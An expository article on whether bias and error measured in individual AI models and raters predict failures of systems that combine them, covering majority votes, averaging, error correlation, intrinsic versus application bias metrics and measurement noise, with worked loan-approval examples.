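# When do measured biases in AI components predict failures of the whole system?

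## Components, systems and the two meanings of bias

Many AI systems combine the outputs of several models, and often of people too, into one result. A bank might ask three language models whether to approve or refuse each loan application, then follow the majority. Developers usually measure error and bias in the components, because a single model is much easier to test than the whole system. The person signing off the loan system then has three sets of test scores but needs to know how the whole system will behave.

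Each language model in the bank's arrangement is a component, meaning a single model, human rater or agent whose behaviour a tester can measure alone. The majority vote is the combination rule, the procedure that produces the system's output from the components' outputs. The system is the components together with that rule, so changing the rule creates a different system even if the components stay the same. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) also had three language models assess credit risk, using records from a German bank, but their models saw one another's answers and discussed each case until they agreed. The same three models could well have reached different decisions under a simple vote.

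### Two meanings of bias

Papers on bias in AI often leave the word undefined. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 of them and found no working definition in 155. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) attributes this partly to the word's several histories. In statistics it means the difference between an estimate and a standard, in electronics the setting of a circuit's zero point, and in work on decisions uneven treatment of groups. The statistical meaning and the one about groups both matter for the loan system, which can be biased in one sense but not the other.

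In the statistical sense, bias is systematic error. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines this as the part of an error that stays constant, or changes predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. In the other sense, bias is group disparity, a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups of people, such as men and women. The *Introduction* to the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* illustrates both with Amazon. If the company's delivery estimates were always a few hours too early, that would be a systematic error, which need not involve any social group. A 2016 investigation found a group disparity in Amazon's free same-day delivery. In many US cities, Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified.

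A component can be biased in either sense without being biased in the other. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants, 10% of each group would default, and two models estimate the risk of default.

| Model | Average estimate for men | Average estimate for women | Systematic error over all applicants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 15% | +5 points | 0 |
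| B | 5% | 15% | 0 | 10 points |

Model A overstates everyone's risk by five points, so subtracting five points corrects it. Model B has the right average, so a tester who checks only the average will find nothing wrong, and subtracting the same amount from every estimate won't fix it. B has a systematic error for each group, and these errors cancel out in the average. But a gap can also arise with no error at all. If 10% of the men and 15% of the women really would default, a model with perfect estimates would still lead the bank to refuse more women. Whether such a gap is unjust is a separate question.

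The law has its own versions of the group meaning. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that US courts distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a group. In hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A screening tool that passes 60% of men and 45% of women falls below that threshold, because 45 is three quarters of 60. The rule compares only selection rates, so it could flag a tool even if all its predictions were correct.

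### Random error, independence and error correlation

Random error is the part of an error that is not systematic. JCGM defines it as varying unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and its average over many repetitions is normally taken to be zero.

With language models a tester can separate the two parts directly, by putting the same question to the same model again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. They split the error as

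error = bias² + variance,

where bias (in the statistical sense) measures how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. Take an applicant who deserves the loan, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. A model that approves on 21 of 30 attempts has an average answer of 0.7. Its bias is 0.3, so bias² is 0.09; its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21; together they give 0.30, the share of attempts on which it was wrong. Most of this model's error is random, and a majority over many repeated attempts would almost certainly come out right. A model that refuses the same applicant 30 times out of 30 has only bias, and repetition does nothing for it.

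Hägele and colleagues found that the random share grew as models reasoned for longer. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute how much scattered answers reveal, because a model may also vary when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations, sampled 20 answers to each, and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models held on average about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Although none of the questions was a loan decision, the result suggests that a strong model mostly repeats its answer to a clear question, even when that answer is wrong, and that a bank gains little from asking one model such a question three times.

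Whether a model counts as biased can depend on whether we test it repeatedly on one file or across many. A model that refuses one particular seasonal worker every time makes a systematic error on that file. Across a thousand files, though, it may make as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals, and so have no overall lean towards refusing. The overall lean matters for forecasting the bank's total lending, but a vote is decided file by file, so the result for the seasonal worker depends on whether the other two models judge that file correctly.

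Two models' errors are independent if learning that one model is wrong on a case doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong too. If each model is wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4%. Error correlation measures the departure from independence. For two such models, it rises evenly from 0 when both are wrong on 4% of cases to 0.5 at 12% and 1 at 20%, where they are always wrong together. It is negative if the models are wrong together less often than they would be by chance.

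Independence in this sense depends little on whether separate companies built the models. Two firms may have trained their models on much the same text, or the bank's form may leave out a fact that any model would need. Either would be a common cause, a shared source of error that makes several components fail on the same case.

### Three models, each wrong on 20% of cases

Suppose the bank tests its three models on 100 past applications with known outcomes, and each model gets 20 wrong. How often the majority is wrong depends on which applications each model gets wrong, and the table gives four possibilities. The counts for independent errors are long-run averages.

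| How the errors fall | No model wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong | Correlation of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two models err together | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% | −0.25 |
| Errors are independent | 51.2 | 38.4 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Errors coincide | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 1 |
| Errors always come in pairs | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.375 |

Every row contains 60 wrong votes. A decision is wrong only when at least two of the three models vote wrong, so 60 wrong votes can produce at most 30 wrong decisions. This happens when each wrong decision has exactly two wrong votes and no other case has any. When all three models fail together, the third wrong vote is surplus, which is why complete correlation produces fewer wrong decisions here than a correlation of 0.375.

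As the last two rows show, more correlation does not always mean a worse vote. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, lists all 28 ways in which three classifiers (models that assign each case to a category) can each be right on exactly 6 of 10 cases. The majority's accuracy ranged from 40% to 90%. In 12 arrangements it beat the 64.8% that independent errors would give, and in 5 it was worse than a single classifier. The worst arrangement had moderate dependence between every pair, while three identical classifiers scored 60%, the same as each one alone. With classifiers right 80% of the time, and 20 or 30 cases, the range was 70% to 100%, the same extremes as in the table above. Kuncheva and colleagues say they do not know which arrangements are likely in real use, so 5 in 28 should not be read as the probability that a majority vote does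 worse than a single classifier.

The top row looks the least likely for current language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. This is good evidence of common causes, but the bank can't use the 60% figure. Its models can only answer "approve" or "refuse", so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The bank needs to know how often both are wrong.

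With one small change, the example also applies to group disparity. Every error is now the refusal of someone who would have repaid, and each model wrongly refuses 20% of such men and 20% of such women, so no model has a gap. If each wrongly refused man is refused by only one model and each wrongly refused woman by exactly two, the majority vote wrongly refuses none of the men and 30% of the women. A fairness test of each model alone, however large, could not reveal this gap, because it comes entirely from how the errors overlap.

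### Three strengths of prediction

When someone says that component measurements predict how a system will behave, they may mean any of three things.

The most demanding kind of prediction is calculating the system's score from the components' scores with a formula. The bank cannot do this because its three scores of 20% are consistent with a system error anywhere from 0% to 30%. It would also need to know how much the components' errors overlap.

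A weaker claim is that systems with better components rank higher. This could hold as a tendency across many systems even where nobody can calculate a system's score, and it may be all that a buyer choosing between two products needs. But the ranking can also reverse. If three models are each wrong on 16% of cases, and exactly two are wrong whenever any is, their majority vote is wrong on 24%. Three worse models, each wrong on 20% of cases but independently, have a majority vote that is wrong on 10.4%. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy and shared errors rise together, so such reversals are a practical worry.

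A system can fail even if all its components pass, though certification by parts assumes otherwise. If the bank tolerates errors on up to 25% of cases, its three models all pass with error rates of 20%, but their majority vote may be wrong on 30% of cases and fail.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that components that are each fair can form an unfair system. They worked mainly with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task get similar chances of a good outcome. Suppose a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for one space on a website. The job advertiser bids for two equally qualified people with probability 0.5 each, which is fair. The household advertiser bids for the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, which can also be fair for selling household goods because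 the first person shops more. If the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento showed that this kind of failure is possible under any rule for settling ties, given two tasks that meet some mild conditions, but their theorem doesn't establish how common such failures are. They also showed that choosing one of the two advertisers at random before looking at the person, and letting only that one decide, gives both people the same chance of seeing the job advertisement. The same components can therefore form a fair or unfair system depending on how they are combined.

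Madigan and colleagues report what looks like a failure of this sort in a working system. When predicting people's incomes, three models had gaps in accuracy between men and women of 0.108 to 0.115, while the group they formed had a gap of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the discussion ran. Under a limit of 0.12, every model would have passed but the group would have failed. With only 488 test cases, though, a difference of about two percentage points could be due to chance.

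Component measurements may support three kinds of prediction about a system: what its error or failure rate will be, whether it will meet a standard that every component meets, and whether better components will make it better. Some of these predictions can hold while others fail. When a system averages numerical scores, its systematic error is the average of the components' systematic errors, so anyone who knows those errors and their signs can calculate it. If every component's error is within five points, the system's error is too. However, better components can make the system worse. Two raters who are off by +4 and −4 average to zero error, while two better raters who are both off by +1 average to an error of +1. In a chain of ten independent steps that must all succeed, better steps do make a better chain, and its success rate is easy to calculate. But if each step works 95% of the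 time, the chain works only about 60% of the time, so it clearly fails a 90% standard that every step meets. The later sections cover which of the three predictions hold for each kind of system, and what a tester has to measure where none of them does.

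## Choosing a component measurement that fits the system's failure

Before collecting component scores, the person testing the bank's loan system should write down which failure matters, specifically enough that it can be checked. For example, the failure could be that, among applicants who would have repaid, the system refuses women at least five percentage points more often than men. This definition gives the outcome, the people to count, the groups to compare and the smallest gap that counts as a failure.

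The next step is to write down exactly how the system combines its components' outputs, because that determines what to measure. The bank takes a majority vote of three models, so its system errs when at least two of them are wrong about the same applicant. The tester therefore needs all three models' answers to the same files, and has to count these shared errors separately for women and men who would have repaid.

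If the bank instead averaged three estimates of default risk, the tester could measure each model's systematic error separately and average the results. But in practice the bank would also refuse everyone above some cut-off, say a 12% risk, and that cut-off is part of the combination rule. Overestimating risk by two points wouldn't change the decision for an applicant whose true risk is 3%, but it would get an applicant at 11% refused. So the tester also needs to know how large the errors are near the cut-off.

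With the failure and the rule on paper, the tester can list what to find out about the components.

| How the system combines its components | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Average of numerical scores | Each component's average systematic error, with its sign; if a cut-off follows, also the errors near the cut-off |
| Majority vote | Joint errors: how often most of the components are wrong on the same case |
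| Backups, where one success is enough | The all-wrong rate, meaning the share of cases on which every component is wrong |
| A judge that accepts or rejects answers | How often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, using answers from this system |
| Pipeline, where each component works on what the previous one passed on | Each stage's error given the earlier stage's actual output, mistakes included |
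| Discussion | How each agent's answer changes after it reads the other agents' messages |

Choosing a measurement is hard for pipelines and discussions because their components receive inputs that ordinary tests leave out. A model that judges complete loan files well may still make mistakes when given another model's faulty summary of a file, or abandon a correct answer when two other agents disagree with it.

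### Bias inside a model and bias in the application

A tester can pick the right quantity and still measure it on the wrong task. Many published bias scores come from word puzzles and short questions unlike anything in a loan application. Such a score is valid for a bank's purpose only if it helps predict how a model will treat applicants.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in applications built on a single language model. They compare bias in the model itself (intrinsic bias) with bias in the application's results (extrinsic bias). The early studies used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The usual intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). To test for gender bias, it calculates how much more similar each male or female word is, on average, to career words than to family words.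 The WEAT score is the difference between the male and female words' averages, divided by the standard deviation across all of these words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and systems that detect hate speech. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased. After each change they measured WEAT again, retrained the application and measured its performance gap between groups. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no general relationship. For pronouns, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector finds) was positive when they altered the finished embeddings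 and negative when they altered the text used to train the embeddings.

The choice of words probably caused some of this mismatch. Many of WEAT's words concern occupations, as does the pronoun test, but hate speech has little to do with careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even for pronouns, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore use WEAT to rank embeddings for the pronoun task, but not to show that the finished application has no gap.

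Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 language models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation, which represent a word differently depending on the sentence around it. They also found mostly weak correlations, and then tried to remove the mismatches one at a time. Their version of WEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the application tests measured toxic language. Switching to toxic and non-toxic words raised the correlation with toxicity in generated text from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender and from 0.19 to 0.56 for religion, but left it at 0.41 for race. The 0.91 is the highest of a dozen recalculated correlations and is based on only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuited to generating text. Keeping only the racial groups that both tests covered helped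 less. It raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19, which could easily be chance.

The choice of test data can also make a component score look more predictive than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with application bias when both were computed on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed on a different dataset, the squared correlation was 0.025, so the measure explained almost none of the variation in application bias. A component test should therefore match the application's task and groups, but testers should check its predictions on new data. The choice of intrinsic measure matters too. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), which fine-tuned five models to classify occupations, some measures correlated strongly with the classifier's bias and others much less.

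Fixing a component may not fix the system, even when their biases are correlated. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) examined the language model RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task. The two tasks were recognising people's occupations from online biographies and flagging toxic comments. Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across terms for social groups. But reducing the bias before fine-tuning hardly changed the finished classifiers. The occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

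Their explanation is that the same stereotypes appear in both the original training text and the fine-tuning data. A stereotype about surgeons would then show up before and after fine-tuning even if none of it carried over from the original model. In their statistical analysis, the make-up of the fine-tuning data explained much more of the final bias than the original model did. The original model's bias score therefore gives some idea of which occupations will do badly, but it is a poor guide to what to repair.

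*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reported a more encouraging result with a different repair. It fine-tuned a model on a related task with an explicit penalty for bias, then fine-tuned it again on the final task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues consider this result compatible with their own findings because the repair was itself a form of fine-tuning.

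### Short tests and realistic tasks

Developers now often use a language model with only a prompt, so there may be no fine-tuning data to overwrite the model's biases. The evidence that biases carry over is somewhat better in this setting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for intrinsic and extrinsic bias and found that biases in pre-trained models can transfer to prompted tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier research found weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuning and stronger ones in studies of prompting and summarisation.

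However, even when a bias generally carries over into use, a short test may not show which model will be worst. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared nine models on what they call a "trick test" and on three more realistic tasks. The trick test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, all about people in the same 40 occupations. Results on the trick test had no significant correlation with results on the realistic tasks, and choosing the least biased model by the trick test worked no better than choosing at random. The realistic tasks didn't predict one another well either, so a realistic test is not enough if it is based on a different use.

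In an earlier version of the paper by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), the middle of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 looked least biased on all three short tests. But it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and metric, fewer than the three that picking a size at random would get right on average.

A small change in the question can matter as much as a change of task. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models about one group at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") or made them choose ("Mary or James?"). They scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. On one set of questions about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0 when it considered men and women separately, but 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose. The difference between the two formats disappeared when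 the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. If the bank's models assess one application at a time, a test that makes them pick between two applicants may greatly overstate the system's bias. If the bank has money for only one of two applicants, testing them one at a time may hide the bias. (The answer format also affects how often several models fail together, which matters for backups.)

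*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences between tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which group should get authority or resources, practically all its answers were stereotypical, compared with 57% when it completed sentences about the same groups. The more obvious test of bias gave the higher score here, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that safety training hides stereotypes on tests that are obviously about bias. The scores also leave out prompts that the model declined to answer, which were 23% of the decisions and under 2% of the sentences. A loan system still has to handle an applicant when the model declines to answer, so the tester can't leave those cases out.

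*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) is the closest test of the step from association to decision. Some Chilean surnames are strongly associated with the country's elite. Abdullah X asked eight recent models to guess the social background of people with elite, common and rare surnames by spreading 100 probability points over the possible answers. The models then scored made-up candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate's qualifications stayed the same while the surname changed.

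Seven of the eight models linked elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points, but its scores for candidates differed by only 0.01 points on average. In five models, including this one, the effect of the surname was provably less than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The other three results were too imprecise or too close to that limit to show whether the effect was that small. The correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

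Equal average scores would not guarantee equal decisions either, because a real system also needs a pass mark, and small score differences can change the decision for candidates close to it. Two of the eight models gave scores about 58 points away from the intended scale on average. A bank that applied one fixed pass mark to all eight would approve very different numbers of applicants depending on the model, whatever their surnames.

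### How noise hides a real relation

Many of these results are low correlations between scores for different models. A low correlation can mean that the component score has little to do with the system's behaviour, but noisy measurement of either can also cause it.

The amount of noise determines a score's reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between models. If the noise in the two scores is independent, then on average

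observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of component score × reliability of system score).

Noise spreads out both sets of scores without making them rise and fall together, so it lowers the correlation between them. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, and the reliability is 0.5 for the component score and 0.6 for the system score. The observed correlation will be 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.49. A reader would conclude that the component score explains about a quarter of the differences between systems, when a perfect measurement of the component would explain about four fifths.

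A small study would probably miss the relation. With nine models, as in the later study by Lum and colleagues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the expected correlation is 0.49, the observed one will usually fall short. Finding no significant correlation among nine models is therefore weak evidence against a strong relation, unless both scores are very reliable.

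We can estimate part of the noise from the 2024 version. For the Llama models, Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts for each of 40 occupations and measured how far the characters leaned towards men or women on a scale from −1 to 1. By their formula, the standard error of this score is at most about 0.03 if all the texts are usable. If the models' real scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability would be above 0.9 and sampling noise would hardly matter, but with a standard deviation of only 0.03 it would be about 0.5.

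This calculation covers only the noise from generating new texts with the same prompt. Rewording the prompt or adjusting a setting can change the scores further. For example, sampling temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. When Cao and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of GPT-2's sentences that a classifier labelled negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. To estimate reliability, a tester can write two sets of prompts for the same purpose, score every model on both and correlate the results. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. With few models or low reliabilities, that estimate is very rough and can exceed 1.

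A noisy component score predicts system failures poorly, even if the underlying relation is strong. The remedy is to measure the component with more prompts or repetitions, which would not help if the score measured the wrong thing.

### Why similar components make prediction look worse

Testing a narrow range of components weakens the correlation, much as noise does. Height predicts weight well among people in general, but much less well among people who are all within two centimetres of each other, because the other causes of weight still vary as much. Suppose a component score correlates at 0.9 with system bias across a wide range of models. If a tester picks models whose scores have only a quarter of that spread, and everything else stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.46. The test's reliability also falls, for example from 0.9 to about 0.36, because the same noise is now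 larger compared with the real differences.

Models on sale at the same time can be very similar on some measures. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested models from five developers on a five-point scale for smoothing over conflict at the expense of the truth. The developers' averages all lay between 2.22 and 2.29, and differences that small are unlikely to predict much. A single unusual model can also make the range look wider than it is for the rest. On two other measures, leaving out one small Llama model moved Meta from fifth place to third.

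*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared benchmark scores with social bias in 24 reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and then use to train another model or select among its outputs. The benchmark scores were associated with racial and religious bias across all 24, but not among models built on the same base model. The relation may be real but hidden among models with the same base because they are too similar, or the base models may differ in some other way that affects both the benchmark score and the bias. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a buyer choosing between two models with the same base shouldn't rely on the benchmark to judge which is less biased.

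Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tried to widen the range of bias scores by deliberately making embeddings more and less biased. This worked better in English than in Spanish, where most of the scores stayed close together, so their Spanish results are weaker evidence that WEAT fails. Noise and a narrow range are a less plausible explanation for the English results, because they pull a correlation towards zero but don't systematically turn a positive one negative, as happened when the researchers altered the training text for the hate speech detector.

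A weak observed correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that components fail to predict the system. It becomes convincing evidence when both scores are reliable and the models differ widely, or when a more direct test agrees with it. Steed and colleagues ran such a test by changing the component, and the result changed little. In another direct test, Abdullah X found that Gemini 3.6 Flash had a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions. Correcting for noise across eight models would not make that association a good predictor of how Gemini 3.6 Flash scored the candidates.

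## Averaged scores: working out which errors cancel

Systems that average their components' scores are the easiest to predict from component measurements, because the system's systematic error is the average of the components' systematic errors. Suppose five raters mark essays out of 100, and their systematic errors are +4, +1, 0, −2 and −3 points. These add up to zero, so the average mark has no systematic error. If all five raters are off by +1 instead, the average is off by +1 too, and adding more raters with the same error wouldn't reduce it.

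Errors of 4, 1, 0, 2 and 3 points could average anywhere from −2 to +2, depending on their signs. Gaps between groups average in the same way. If three models overstate women's default risk relative to men's by 1, 2 and 3 points, their average overstates it by 2.

### How much random error remains

Random errors cancel too, but only as far as the raters' errors are unrelated. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived a general expression for the error of an average. Leaving aside noise in the true values, it says that for n components

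expected squared error of the average = (average bias)² + average variance / n + (1 − 1/n) × average covariance.

The covariance of two components' errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the errors have the same variance, the covariance is the correlation times that variance.

The formula follows from writing each rater's error as a fixed bias plus a random part that averages zero. The error of the average is then the average bias plus the average random part. The expected square of this error is the squared average bias, which is the formula's first term, plus the variance of the average random part, because the cross term is zero in expectation. Expanding that variance gives n² products of random parts, whose sum is divided by n². In expectation, the n products that pair a rater with itself are variances, and the n(n − 1) that pair different raters are covariances.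 After the division, these give the second and third terms.

Suppose each of the five raters has a random error with variance 25, or a standard deviation of five points. If their errors are independent, the average has a variance of 25/5 = 5. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.4, each pair's covariance is 10 and the variance of the average is 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. Adding more raters of the same kind could bring that variance closer to 10 but never below it.

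| Systematic errors of the five raters | Average squared error of a single rater | Squared error of the average, independent errors | Squared error of the average, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +1, 0, −2, −3 | 31 | 5 | 13 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 26 | 6 | 14 |

The raters in the second row are better individually but form a slightly worse panel. Correlation matters much more than bias in this example, and a tester can't detect it by examining the raters one at a time. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* points out that the bias term depends only on the individual estimators. Measuring the covariance term requires at least two components to score the same cases.

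### What disagreement reveals

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used a second formula, now known as the ambiguity decomposition. For any single case,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the components − average squared distance of the components from their own average.

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the short proof line by line. Each component's error is the error of the average plus that component's distance from the average. The distances add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square and average the errors. For example, if an essay deserves 50 and the raters give it 54, 51, 50, 48 and 47, the average mark is exactly right, and the raters' average squared error and their spread are both 6.

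Calculating the spread doesn't require the right answers, so Krogh and Vedelsby could measure it on unlabelled data. A bank could likewise calculate how much lower the squared error of its averaged risk estimate is than a typical model's for this month's applicants, years before it knows who defaults. To estimate the average's actual error, it would still need the models' errors on past cases.

The formula compares the average with a typical component, and the best component may still do better than the average. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports such a case for forecasts of how well new ventures would do. A ranking that combined the best human expert with the best model had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the correlation for the model's ranking alone.

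The formula also doesn't imply that more disagreement means less error. If the rater who gave 54 gives 64 instead, the spread rises from 6 to 38, but the raters' average squared error rises from 6 to 42, and the average mark is now two points too high. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) raises this objection to using the formula as proof that diverse groups are more accurate, and cites forecasting data in which a wider spread went with larger errors.

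The formula holds only for arithmetic averages and squared errors. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that it is "often erroneously cited as the reason why all ensembles work". They derive similar formulas for some other measures of error, each with its own rule for combining outputs. Majority votes have no such guarantee, which is why the bank's majority could be wrong more often than any of its three models.

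### How averaging exposes a small shared bias

Averaging reduces random error, so it can reveal a bias that was too small to detect reliably in any one component. Suppose ten components each have a bias of 0.5 points, and testers estimate each bias with a standard error of 0.4. A typical estimate is 1.25 standard errors from zero, and testers would find a significant bias at the 5% level in only about a quarter of tests. If the ten estimates have independent errors, their average has a standard error of 0.4/√10, or 0.13. The same 0.5-point bias is now almost four standard errors from zero.

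Testers can catch such a bias early by averaging the components' test results before declaring each component unbiased. Averaging helps less if they use the same test cases for every component, because the estimates then tend to err in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.4 between the estimates, the standard error of the average would be 0.27 and the bias would just miss significance.

If the bank applies a cut-off to the averaged score, the same small bias can produce a much larger disparity between groups. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 12%, and a man and a woman both have a true risk of 11%. Each model's estimates are correct on average for men but two percentage points too high for women, and its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points. Using one model, the bank would refuse the man 40% of the time and the woman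 60%. Averaging 16 such models with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to one point, and the bank would then refuse the man 16% of the time and the woman 84%. The gap in refusals grows from 20 percentage points to 68, although the bias in the scores is still two points.

Averaging narrows the gap in refusal rates for applicants far from the cut-off. If both applicants have a true risk of 5%, a single model would refuse the man 4% of the time and the woman 11%, while the average would almost never refuse either. Whether averaging widens the bank's overall gap therefore depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off.

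### People and models judging headlines

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found a bias of this kind in averaged judgements. They asked 18 language models how likely news headlines were to be real, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier study. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups, for instance by exchanging "men" and "women". They measured gender bias as the average rating (from 0 to 1) for good news about men minus the average rating for good news about women.

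On the altered headlines, 16 of the 18 models rated good news about women as more believable, but only a minority of the 18 had a statistically significant bias. The models' average bias was −0.11. Averaging the ratings within groups of eight models also gave a bias of −0.11, which was statistically significant. Averaging made the bias easier to detect but didn't make it larger than the components' biases would predict. Abels and Lenaerts say that averaging can exacerbate biases, but that didn't happen here.

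They also measured how similar the raters' errors were, using the Q-statistic:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right),

where each phrase stands for a number of headlines. Q is 0 if two raters' errors are unrelated, and 1 if one rater's mistakes all fall on headlines that the other also gets wrong. It averaged 0.387 between people and 0.855 between models. Combining raters in groups raised accuracy from 55% to 61.1% for people and from 61% to 65.2% for models, so the models started higher but gained less.

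Mixing people and models didn't cancel the gender bias, even though their errors are less similar, because both were biased in the same direction. The average bias was −0.09 in groups of people and −0.10 in mixed groups.

Weighted averages did better. Abels and Lenaerts applied a method that learns separate weights for different kinds of headline to groups of people and the models that scored best on a general knowledge test. Accuracy reached 81.3%, and the gender bias on altered headlines almost disappeared. Learning such weights requires past cases with known answers, which a bank would have only for loans it granted.

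### Biases that differ from question to question

A component with no overall bias can still be badly biased on individual questions, like the model that always refused the same seasonal worker. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this by repeatedly asking ten fairly small models the same 529 questions, each calling for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

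The errors of one model, Qwen3-8B, averaged −0.04 over all the questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. But across the ten models, the typical bias on a single question was about two orders of magnitude. These question-level biases made up 87% of the squared error, so averaging more answers to the same question could have removed at most the other 13%. Averaging five answers from the same model reduced the average size of the error by about 6%.

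Averaging one answer from each of five different models reduced the error by 25.8% compared with a typical model in the group, and the average was also more accurate than the best of the five. The models' biases on a given question had a correlation of about 0.6, so they partly cancelled. Some of that correlation came from bad reference answers, such as 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors, which made every model look wrong in the same direction. Leaving out the 144 most suspicious questions lowered the correlation across all ten models from 0.63 to 0.41, but question-level bias still made up 82% of the squared error.

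To predict how an average will perform, a tester therefore needs each component's errors on the same individual questions.

### Averaged forecasts

Researchers usually judge forecasts of yes-or-no events by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the score is a squared error, both formulas apply to averaged forecasts.

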